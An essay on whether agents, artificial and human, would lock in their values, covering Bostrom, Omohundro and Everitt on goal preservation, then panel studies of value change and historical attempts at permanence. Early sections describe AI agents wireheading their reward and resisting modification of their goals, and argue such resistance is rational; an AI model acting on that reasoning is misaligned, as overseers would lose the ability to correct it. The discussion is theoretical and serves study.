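Bostrom posted an early version of the argument, *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), to an internet mailing list. It concerns a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) that is also autopotent. Suppose its makers reward it with pleasure for solving a hard physics problem. If the pleasure is all it ultimately wants, it doesn't need to solve the problem. It can switch the pleasure on itself, as intensely as possible and for as long as it likes. It could even put itself into the exact state it would have been in after solving the problem.

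Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist, one that cares only about its own pleasure. He proposed giving the agent a goal outside itself. A machine that wants the physics problem solved wouldn't achieve that goal by making itself blissful or falsely believing it had succeeded, because the problem would still be unsolved. Pleasure could still partly motivate the machine, for example if it also thought it bad to tamper directly with its own motivation.

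"Stable" has to mean something like "still working" here, because a machine in permanent bliss also has perfectly stable values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent, rewarded for winning, that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal. It sets its satisfaction to the maximum whatever happens on the board. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the goal back. So an autopotent pleasure-seeker could be locked in too, and might defend its state quite hard. A person who cared only about feeling good could take the same shortcut in a plastic world. But most parents want their children to be safe, and wouldn't accept a pill that only made them believe it.

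Five days later, Hanson (1997) replied in the same thread with another solution, which he credited to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. The system could prefer stability in one of the areas it controls, so that it wants to do what you say and wants to keep wanting this. In Hanson's version, somebody has to build in the preference for stability. Among people, the solution would apply to those who already value constancy and those whom a parent or government had designed to value it. Bostrom later argued more generally that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal.

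The 1997 post ends with a prediction about people as well as machines. As agents gain knowledge and power, what happens in the world increasingly depends on what they want. Bostrom thought that once they could choose their desires, for instance with better psychoactive drugs, their higher-order desires would determine their lower-order ones. The long-term future would then depend mainly on the limits of physics and the higher-order desires of whoever held the most power when the technology arrived. He thought this might make the future much easier to predict.

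If this prediction is right, it matters a great deal when the technology for editing values is invented. European rulers in 1600 would probably have used it against heresy, while a modern health service might start with depression. But the prediction assumes that people have higher-order desires about most of what they want. Many smokers have a view about their craving, but few people have a considered view on how much they ought to like music. Advertisers, fashion or chance might determine desires like these instead.

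### Why agents would protect their goals

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the system acts to get the highest expected score. Bostrom calls this tendency to protect the utility function "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

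The argument starts with an agent whose final goal concerns the future, such as keeping an orchard alive for thirty years. Its actions next year will depend on the goals it has then. If it has lost this goal by then, it will probably do less for the orchard, and the orchard will be less likely to survive. By its current goal, that outcome is worse, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. This applies only to final goals, because an agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better method.

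Bostrom thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive. A software agent that can copy itself may not mind losing a particular body, as long as something with the same goals carries on. People seem to care more about surviving than about keeping their goals, but he thinks this is because survival is one of the things they want for its own sake.

Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. Its behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have by then, so it picks one that is easy to satisfy. An ignorant agent doesn't foresee that a new utility function will change its behaviour, so it may accidentally wreck its own plans. A realistic agent foresees this and scores the future by its present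 utility function. They proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent avoids changes to its utility function that would affect its behaviour. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

The proof assumes that utility functions depend only on what happens in the world. Two histories with the same events get the same score, even if the agent had different goals in each. So the agent cannot care, as people plainly can, about what kind of agent it becomes.

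In *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), Gallow instead asked what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In one simple case, the agent first decides whether to keep its desires and then chooses between outcomes A and B. If it changes its desires, it will certainly choose B, but if it keeps them, it can choose whichever outcome it likes better. There are therefore three possible futures, and in two of them the agent has kept its desires. Gallow concludes that the agent is more likely than not to keep them. If each future is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability is two in three, and with ten outcomes instead of two it would be ten in eleven.

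Agents in this model tend to keep their desires because doing so leaves them more options they might like. There are exceptions, such as an agent Gallow imagines that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press only the right-hand button, and pressing that one restores the original goal. This agent best achieves its goals by changing them. Gallow also warns that being more likely to do something is not the same as being likely to do it. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that the values six AI models stated stayed stable through more than 100 self-modifications, but evidence from real systems gives the theory only weak support so far.

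### Scoring a pill by present values

For example, suppose that Marta, at setting 100, scores the next thirty years by giving 100 points if the orchard survives and 10 if she has her weekends free. Without the pill, she will work most weekends and the orchard will have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so she expects 90 points.

The pill would lower the value she gives the orchard to 60 points. She would then value her weekends at 50, so she would stop working at weekends, and the orchard's chance would fall to 70 per cent. By her present values, that future is worth 80 points, 70 for the orchard and 10 for the weekends. She refuses the pill, although she knows she'd be pleased with it afterwards.

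| Option | Chance the orchard survives | Weekends | Score by present values | Score by her values at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 90% | Working | 90 | 54 |
| Pill | 70% | Free | 80 | 92 |
| Pill plus frost protection | 85% | Free | 95 | 101 |

A general formula for this loss appears in the discussion under *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Let E_V(U) be the score, measured by values U, of a future in which someone pursues values V. The loss to U from replacing U with V is E_U(U) − E_V(U), which for Marta is 90 − 80, or 10 points. If she did end up at 60 and the doctor offered an antidote, she would expect to lose 92 − 54, or 38 points on her new scale, so she would refuse that too. Each version of Marta wants to stay as she is, so whichever exists first has an advantage.

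A side benefit can change Marta's decision. Suppose a neighbour who finds her devotion tiresome offers to install frost protection if she takes the pill. The equipment would raise the orchard's chance at setting 60 from 70 to 85 per cent. Taking the pill is now worth 95 points to the present Marta, so she takes it, partly for the orchard's sake. She would take it for any benefit that raised the chance above 80 per cent.

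*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives harsher examples of such bargains. A chess robot would normally resist having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might take money to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that preserve part of its old ones.

Marta would do better still if she could get the frost protection without taking the pill. At technological maturity she probably could, and she could probably get most other practical benefits without changing her values too. If worry about the orchard keeps her awake, she could fix her sleep and leave her values alone, if the two can be separated. Side benefits would therefore justify fewer changes of value than they do today. The benefits that still justified a change would mostly come from other people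 who care what she values, like the neighbour.

Bostrom listed several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, and two of them are social. In one, others have preferences about the agent's goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate. In the other, the agent wants to show others that it will keep its word, so it makes promise-keeping a final goal and lets them check. An agent that expects blackmail could likewise make itself hate giving in so much that nobody tries. Agents that could change their goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals with each other, and technological maturity would make such deals easier because others could inspect the edit. But a commitment that the agent could undo tomorrow would convince nobody, so changes made for this reason would tend to be permanent.

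An agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Saving memory would matter less to a rich civilization, unless many minds were competing for the same computers. Bostrom's remaining case is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but it may be the most important one for people.

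### How the argument extends to people

Armstrong predicted in 2018 that the argument would apply more and more to humans as they learned to modify themselves, and that people who could fine-tune their values would start to stabilise them. He also thought that longer lives would strengthen their reasons for doing so. Even a small yearly risk of losing a value adds up over a long life. Someone with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a value has about a 60 per cent chance of still holding it after 50 years, but only a chance of roughly 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 years. To have even odds of keeping it for 1,000 years, they would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent.

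He added that powerful AI systems might become very good at manipulating people's values, perhaps on behalf of other people, and that people might fix their values just to protect themselves. Even people who like changing might do this, since they may still object to a company deciding how they change. But Marta could protect herself without fixing all her values, by having the doctor block edits by anyone else and keeping the right to make her own. A complete fix also wouldn't protect her from lies. Someone could get her to sell the orchard, without changing her final values, by persuading her that her father had wanted her to sell it.

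Armstrong expected that if many people fixed their values, family life would change, since parents could give children values that would last. Many pre-adolescents would object to going through adolescence, so some people might keep children's values with adult intelligence, an idea he traces to Bostrom. Arguments between strangers might become calmer, because nobody could hope to change anyone's values, but humanity might also split into groups with incompatible values. He still expected compromise, and thought some disagreements would turn out to be about facts rather than values. Much would depend on when people fixed their values. Someone who did so at twelve would keep a twelve-year-old's values for centuries, and the decision would be right according to those values.

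MacAskill makes a related argument in his essay for Forethought about a technology he calls strong self-modification, which would let people choose precisely what to believe and prefer. He thinks it is clearest for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences engineers could find in their code, though biological people might get it later. A religious zealot might choose to be certain that a particular religion is true, so that no evidence could ever change their mind. A political extremist might choose permanent devotion to a party to prove loyalty. MacAskill expects pressure on moderate people too, because a community might expect its members to make themselves permanently abhor forbidden views.

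The zealot's choice does not follow from goal-content integrity. If the zealot's final goal is to do God's will, whether this religion is the right guide to it is a factual question, and an agent that wants to achieve its goal should stay able to correct its mistakes. Locking in the belief makes sense only if the zealot values faith for its own sake or thinks a mistake is impossible. The extremist resembles Bostrom's agent that changes its goals to impress others. Both could end up locked in without reasoning about how best to achieve their present goals.

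Even people who don't fix their values at first could end up with values that depend heavily on their early choices. In MacAskill's example of the religious teacher, whichever teacher the student happens to meet first could determine the values the student ends up with. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people modifying themselves will also hold power for an extremely long time.

### Wants that people have no reason to protect

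In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the argument's central step. They argue that instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to one's ends, doesn't require anyone to keep a goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and stops on the second day. They conclude that she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal while she had it and had no such goal to fail when she stopped.

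In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic uses this example to argue that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because at that moment she still wanted the wall blue and knew it wouldn't be if she gave up the goal. Southan answers that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational, but that the paper claims only that dropping one is not irrational and makes no prediction about what agents will do. The argument for lock-in therefore mostly still holds as a prediction. If Marian cares on the first day about how the wall ends up, she will press the button, whether or not rationality requires it.

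Many ordinary wants don't work like this. In another example from the discussion, Ronya wants to eat cake when someone offers it to her. She drops the goal one Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. It's hard to see what she has lost, since she probably wanted to eat cake on Tuesday only if she still wanted it then. Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash may have been similar, and he might not have minded if he had expected to go back to the Rolling Stones. Marta, however, thinks the orchard should survive even if she stops caring about it. Goal-content integrity gives people a reason to protect wants like hers, but little reason to protect those like Ronya's.

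Sotala made a similar distinction in the discussion of Armstrong's post. He values nature, literature and democracy, but says he would not mind if his descendants replaced them with something he couldn't understand, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. He wants to enjoy some of these things himself but doesn't need other people to. On that view, a person might fix in place a concern about suffering and let nearly all their other values change.

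People would also have to work out which group each of their wants belongs in. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Armstrong goes further and says that human values are under-determined, since nobody has thought carefully about every situation. Marta has never considered whether her promise would still bind her if the orchard needed more water than the village could spare. A doctor who fixed her values would have to settle that question for her, and would make any mistake permanent. Values can also conflict, and Bostrom notes that people may want to change some to reduce the inconsistency. These are good reasons to wait before fixing any values, but weaker reasons to let them drift, because someone who is unsure what they value could still want to protect their ability to find out.

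A taste for growth or novelty creates a different problem. Suppose Marta gives 15 points to becoming a somewhat different person. Taking the pill that lowered her score by 10 points now scores 95, against 90 for refusing it, even without frost protection. Surveys could measure how many people feel this way. But by the same reasoning, she has grounds to protect her taste for growth, since a later Marta without it might stop changing. She could keep that one value fixed for a thousand years while most of her other values changed.

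### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

Marta may have no way of knowing some of the numbers in her table. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes a core belief, value or practice. Her main example of both is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that new parents often reorganise their core preferences and life goals around the child. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, explains her argument using the example of someone deciding whether to become a vampire. That person can't know how good it would be without knowing what it is like, and can't know what it is like without becoming one, so they can't compare the two lives.

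Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees a change in their preferences should decide by their earlier preferences alone or also by their later ones. Everitt's realistic agent always uses its earlier preferences. People are less consistent. After having a child, many parents prefer to have had that particular child, which they could not have preferred before. Sebo and Paul point out that the earlier and later selves may disagree even in their higher-order preferences, so asking what someone wants to want may not settle which self to trust.

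Bostrom also discusses parenthood as a case where people willingly change their final values. Someone who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. They may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the new values that come with them. Either way, they are acting on values they have now. So the decision doesn't refute the view that people judge changes by their present values, but it shows that those values can lead people to choose a very large change.

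The difficulty Paul raises is greatest when an option's value depends on what it feels like. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't tell whether she'd enjoy it. But she can predict that she'd bite people, and if she cares about not biting people, she has a reason to refuse. Likewise, Marta doesn't need to know what indifference feels like to see that it would endanger the orchard. Bostrom's 1997 distinction applies here too. Someone whose goals lie outside themselves can often assess a change by its consequences, while someone who cares about the quality of their own experience may have to guess.

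Paul answers that people can rationally choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, to find out what it is like. That may explain why someone would choose any such experience, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them, since becoming a monk would be a revelation too. Marta couldn't settle the choice by asking an edited software copy of herself either, because the copy might recommend its new values just because it had them. A better test would be to restore her old values after a trial and let her keep the memories, if that is possible. She'd have to arrange the restoration in advance, because the changed Marta might refuse it.

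### Small steps and stable rules

Marta went from 100 to zero by lowering her setting ten points at a time. Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes the same kind of slide. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer, but accepts $1 million to take one that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, since he could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist. Suppose his reluctance starts at 100, and at each level he is comfortable with dropping 5 points but no more. At 100 he plans to stop at 95, but at 95 he is comfortable with 90, and so on until he is killing people in the streets.

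Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that Gandhi commits to defending. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most precious possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. After the fifth pill he may regret the arrangement, but he would still have a strong reason to stop.

Even without a fence, foresight could limit how far Gandhi slides. Suppose he knows that the offers continue down to zero and that every later version of him will reason equally well. At 5, he would take the remaining pills, because zero is within 5 points. At 6, he would refuse, because one more pill would take him to 5 and from there to zero, a drop of 6. Knowing that he would stop at 6, he would go down to 6 from anywhere between 7 and 11, but would refuse at 12. The same reasoning gives a stopping point at every multiple of 6, so the original Gandhi would take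 four pills, stop at 96 and collect $4 million. With a binding oath, he could safely take five.

So Gandhi slides into murder only if he fails to look ahead. With future technology, he could also bind himself very easily by adding a wish to stay at 95. His values would then have drifted slightly before locking in.

The calculation works only because he knows how much each pill will affect his pacifism. Real changes to values can be harder to recognise. Surgeons operated on Mr. B. to relieve his compulsions, and nobody expected the operation to make him a fan of Johnny Cash. Someone who lives for centuries might make thousands of useful edits, each with a small side effect on their values, without finding any single edit worth refusing.

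Armstrong describes a related danger. A process with what he calls a local stopping rule ends when the person at that point wants no further change, and by then it can be very far from where it began. His examples include lotus-eaters, who have followed pleasure so far that they no longer want to wake up, and digital workers who, much as in Sotala's forecast, outsource their thinking until nobody is left to object. He suggests penalising movement away from the starting values, though he would leave himself some room for change.

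One reply to all these cases is that people could hold their higher-order values stable while their lower ones changed. MacAskill allows for this, since he counts a recipe for reflecting on and changing one's values among the values that might persist. Goal-content integrity also supports it, because an agent with a firm view about how its values should change has a reason to protect that view. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect people to fix some of their values. People who know that they have a goal outside themselves, and can foresee what an edit would do to it, would probably protect that goal, along with any firm rules they had about how to change. The theory gives much less reason to expect them to fix their tastes, unsettled opinions or whole personality.

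How stable the rest would be depends on the rule. If Marta's rule is that she will never go below 90, the orchard is fairly safe. If her rule is to accept any value that still seems right after a year's thought, she could keep the rule for a thousand years and still sell the orchard in the third year. The student who has fixed a wish to obey a teacher will change whenever the teacher does. If Bostrom was right in 1997, the rules of a few powerful people could matter more than everyone else's, unless rivals who adapted faster replaced them.

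## Surveys and experiments on how values change and which changes people want

Most adults' values change slowly, even though nobody has yet had the option of fixing them. The evidence comes mainly from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every few years. Psychologists have also asked people how much they expect to change, and which of their traits they would alter with a drug. These answers are directly relevant to the theory of lock-in, which assumes that people can foresee how their values might change and that they would mind.

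### How much adults change

People often give different answers to the same question without having changed their minds, because they misread it or have no firm opinion and make one up on the spot. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated this noise from lasting change using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three groups for four years each and interviewed everyone three times. The 183 items they analyzed covered politics, religion, family, race and social habits.

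Suppose someone rates their agreement with a statement at 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If they have really changed their mind, the best forecast for the third interview is 4. If they have a settled outlook and each answer strays from it at random, the best forecast is the average, which is 3. Kiley and Vaisey fitted a formula that covers both cases and everything in between:

forecast = a + b × [f × second answer + (1 − f) × first answer]

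Here a is a constant and b measures how predictable people's answers are. The weight f is 0.5 if outlooks are settled and rises towards 1 if changes last. For most items f was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 items, about 40 per cent, showed no evidence of lasting change.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched their answer between the first and second interviews. If every switch had been noise, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably a bit low, because some of the 129 would also have truly changed. If everyone who truly changed kept their new answer and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, then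 37 people truly changed, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, and most of the switches were still noise.

Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting change in under 1 per cent of people on most items and never in more than 5 per cent. Lasting change was more common in views on gay rights, which the public was debating intensely at the time, and in things that other people help to maintain, such as churchgoing and party membership.

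Four years is a short time, and the method misses any change that affects everyone equally. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels and found lasting change on most questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two results are closer than they look. People in Lersch's data moved on average by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would take someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd.

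Edelmann and colleagues then analysed 609 items from seven panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They divided the variation in answers into lasting differences between people, gradual change within people, and noise. Excluding noise, change within people accounted for a median of 9.4 per cent of the variation and at most 26 per cent. It was highest for questions about things that had themselves changed, such as a person's finances or confidence in particular leaders, and very low for religious identity and gender roles. But the "lasting differences" include any changes from before the panel began, and following people for longer on the same question usually revealed more change.

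The panels also mostly measure attitudes rather than final values. A woman who changes her mind about abortion law may have learned something about how the law works while still caring about the same things. So the panels may overstate how much final values change. They may also miss some changes, because a person can give the same answer at different ages for different reasons.

### Change without changes of mind

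In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults seldom change their minds, much of a shift like this must come from generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Kiley and Vaisey think most attitudes change this way. American opinion on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana shifted strongly in the same years. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, but that the shift on marijuana came mainly from new generations.

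To see how fast replacement can work, suppose that 40 per cent of adults hold a view and none of them ever drops it. Each year 2 per cent of adults die, whatever their views, and the same number of young people reach adulthood, of whom only 10 per cent hold the view. After 30 years, about 55 per cent of the original adults are still alive, and support has fallen to about 26 per cent.

People at technological maturity might not die of old age, but their society's values could still change, because the arrival of new people matters as much as the deaths. If nobody in the example died and the young kept arriving at 2 per cent a year, support would still fall to about 27 per cent, as newcomers increasingly outnumbered the holdouts. A society of people who live for thousands of years would lose this source of change only if it had few children, or if parents could fix their children's values.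 It probably would have few children eventually, since a population that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles every 35 years.

It also isn't clear that people would stay settled for that long. On some questions, such as whether other people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change only in people aged 30 or under. This may be because young brains are more flexible or because young people are still choosing their friends and jobs, but the panel data don't show which. Older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until their own parents are old. Someone who lived for centuries might face many more questions like that.

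The longest study here, *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), compared people's personalities at two points fifty years apart. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between people's standing on a trait in adolescence and in old age averaged 0.31. Between 20 and 60 per cent of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. Personality traits aren't values, but the result suggests that little change over four years isn't good evidence of little change over a lifetime.

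Over a 1,000-year life, Lersch's average change of 0.07 standard deviations per decade would add up to 7 standard deviations if every decade's change went in the same direction, and the person would be unlike anyone now alive. If each decade's direction were random, the total would typically be about 0.7, an ordinary difference between neighbours, because the sum of random steps grows only with the square root of their number.

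### How well people foresee it

People tend to report that they have changed a lot in the past ten years but expect to change much less in the next ten. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and named this pattern in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They recruited nearly all the participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80 per cent were women.

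In the part on values, 2,717 people rated how important they found ten values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then rated them again as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of, say, 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but was still present in people over 50.

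In a smaller online study of 170 people, some participants said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, and others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform that week. The first group's average was $129 and the second's was $80. People in the first group seemed to assume that their tastes would stay the same.

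Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they changed. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed, the 30-year-olds might have been right to predict less change. The researchers had tried to rule this out for personality with a separate panel of 3,808 Americans, who took two personality tests about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In the French sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality, which suggests that people remembered the amount of change accurately but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values, but they found the same gap between remembered and predicted change when they asked about facts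 that are hard to misremember, including the name of a person's best friend.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which Berreby described for Big Think. People can be sure they will change without knowing how. Someone who expects a share price to move may still give today's price as their best guess for next year, and someone who expects to change can sensibly predict that each of their tastes will stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues had asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. The gap between reported and predicted change appeared again, which answers Ellenberg fairly well, but this question also depends on memory.

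In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (2017), Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky tracked the same people over time instead of comparing different people. They followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students rated their personality and values at the start and predicted how they would rate them at the end. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. On average they underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed, and they underestimated future change more.

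But noise makes people look more changeable than they are. "Actual" change compares answers from two sittings months apart, so random differences between the sittings count as change. Predictions and memories contain less of this noise because they come from the same sitting as the ratings they are compared with. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, and the one with more consistent answers over two weeks was the only measure that did not show the general pattern. Noise also weakens the 2013 check on memory. If some of the change in the American panel was noise, the French participants may have remembered more change than they had experienced.

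The students as a whole also expected to improve more than they did, which random noise cannot explain. Those whose personality scores fell during the year had expected to gain nearly 4 points out of 100 but lost 12 on average, though some of these apparent declines were probably chance. The students were thinking about getting better and mostly did not consider that they might get worse.

A dispute over life satisfaction arose from another problem of measurement. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans through three interviews about nine years apart and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same panel and concluded the opposite. Harris and Busseri had relied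 mainly on averages, which hide changes that cancel out, such as when one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two. But even on the measure of individual change that the critics prefer, Harris and Busseri's figures are mixed, with 36 per cent expecting too little change, 38 per cent about right and 26 per cent expecting too much. Life satisfaction also isn't a value, and it responds to events nobody can predict.

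The most recent evidence comes from *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), which examined what people believe about human beings in general. Amanda Wright and four colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their answers with panel data on 166,971 people in four countries. According to Silicon Canals, respondents put the five main personality traits among the seven most stable characteristics. All five changed more than respondents thought in the full comparison. Extraversion, for example, fell by 0.78 standard deviations. A reviewer warned in the review file published by Communications Psychology (2026) that older people tend to describe themselves more flatteringly, which may exaggerate such changes.

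So people probably expect too little change in themselves, especially for the worse, but the error may be much smaller than the early results suggested. Its size may also depend on where people live. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found cultural differences between Japanese and American adults.

### Which traits people would change

People are more willing to take a drug to improve their concentration than to change their character. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) described such drugs to young, healthy people in four studies and asked whether they would take them. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Of the 19 traits, they considered reflexes and rote memory the least fundamental and self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most, according to Mind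 Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008). Their most common objection was that the change would not be authentic.

The reluctance depended on how a drug was described. When an advertising line presented it as enabling a person's true self rather than enhancing it, people became as interested in changing fundamental traits as other traits. Whether people thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

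Some bloggers took the study to mean that few people want more empathy. Philosophy, Etc. (2009) replied that the study doesn't show this, because it asked only about drugs. Someone who refuses an empathy pill may still try to be kinder, or may think they are already kind enough.

In five experiments, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (*The Essential Moral Self*, 2014) described people who had lost or changed part of their minds, for example through a brain injury or a drug, and asked how far each was still the same person. Participants thought changes to moral traits altered a person's identity more than changes to memory, personality or perception did. This fits the reluctance that Riis and colleagues found, but participants were mostly judging imaginary cases. Judging that a change would make someone a different person also isn't the same as refusing it, since a violent man, for example,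 might want to become a different person.

Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin came closer to measuring what people want in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020). They asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits. People wanted to change traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness more than honesty, compassion and fairness, even after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for their current level of each trait. They didn't ask about drugs, so a dislike of pills can't fully explain why people are reluctant to alter their moral traits.

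Most adults want to change some aspect of their personality, according to research cited in *Volitional Personality Change in Adolescence* (2026), a study of 245 German teenagers. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could make such changes with coaching from a phone app. Each of the 1,523 participants picked a trait to increase or decrease and used the app for three months. Most wanted to become less anxious, more organised or more outgoing.

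Those who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of about half a standard deviation, and those who wanted less reported a slightly larger decrease. Friends and relatives noticed smaller increases and did not clearly notice the decreases. The changes were still there three months later. But the comparison group got the app after only one month, so most of the trial had no comparison group. Participants also knew how they were trying to change, which may have biased their answers. In *Is Personality Fixed After 30?*, CogniFit, which sells brain training, describes a 2025 trial in which both younger and older adults changed in emotional stability and extraversion after structured training.

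If the app's figures are roughly right, its users changed a trait in three months about as much as the average person changes in the fifty years that *Sixteen going on sixty six* covered. That makes the panel results a poor guide to what people would do with better tools. Adults may have stayed much the same partly because changing was slow and difficult.

### From hypothetical pills to real ones

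People's reluctance to alter their moral traits supports part of the prediction that they would lock in their values. Someone like Marta, who thinks of her promise to her father as part of who she is, would probably refuse a pill that weakened it. Goal-content integrity predicts this, though people in these studies gave authenticity as their reason rather than the consequences for what they cared about.

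Refusing to change a value is different from making it permanent. None of these studies offered people a way to permanently fix their values, and the same concern for authenticity might make them refuse that too. A population could turn down both kinds of pill, and its values could keep changing at their present slow rate.

Values could also drift when people edit traits they are happy to change. Many would like to be less anxious, and a drug that calmed Marta's nerves might also weaken her guilt about breaking her promise. Riis and colleagues' advertising experiment suggests a more direct route, since a company could sell indifference to Marta by advertising it as the freedom to be herself.

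Poor foresight could lead to either drift or lock-in. People who don't expect their values to get worse have little reason to protect them, so they may leave them open to drift. But someone who believes she has finished changing would also see little risk in making her values permanent. She might do so for a small benefit, such as her community's approval, much as people offered $129 for a concert in ten years by a band they might no longer like by then.

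All of this is weak evidence about people who can actually edit themselves. Participants in the drug surveys only imagined taking a pill, so they felt no side effects and had no rivals at work who had already taken it. They were mostly young or middle-aged people in rich countries, who could expect to live for decades rather than centuries. Someone who would refuse a drug for self-confidence at 20 might take it at 200, after everyone she competes with has done so. Participants also answered only once, while someone with the tools to edit herself could reconsider her refusal every day.

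Patients with adjustable treatments could provide a better test. For example, researchers could ask people who have lived with a brain stimulator both on and off which of the resulting changes they would make permanent.

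## The historical argument that values could become permanent

Most adults change their values slowly, but whole societies have changed theirs enormously over centuries. Rulers have often tried to stop such changes. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade in 1209 to eradicate the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them in twenty years, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England had less success. She burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

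MacAskill thinks past rulers failed to make their values last because they lacked the means, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree. On this view, the record does not show that permanent values are impossible. They argue that historians can identify what caused values to change in the past, and that advanced technology could remove those causes. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will go while the wheel is spinning, but it always settles in one slot. A real wheel stops because of friction, though, so the comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the causes of change will run out.

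### Conquest and foreign influence

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that it could otherwise have lasted much longer, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator and his own generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the Aztec empire as another example. It had existed for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded.

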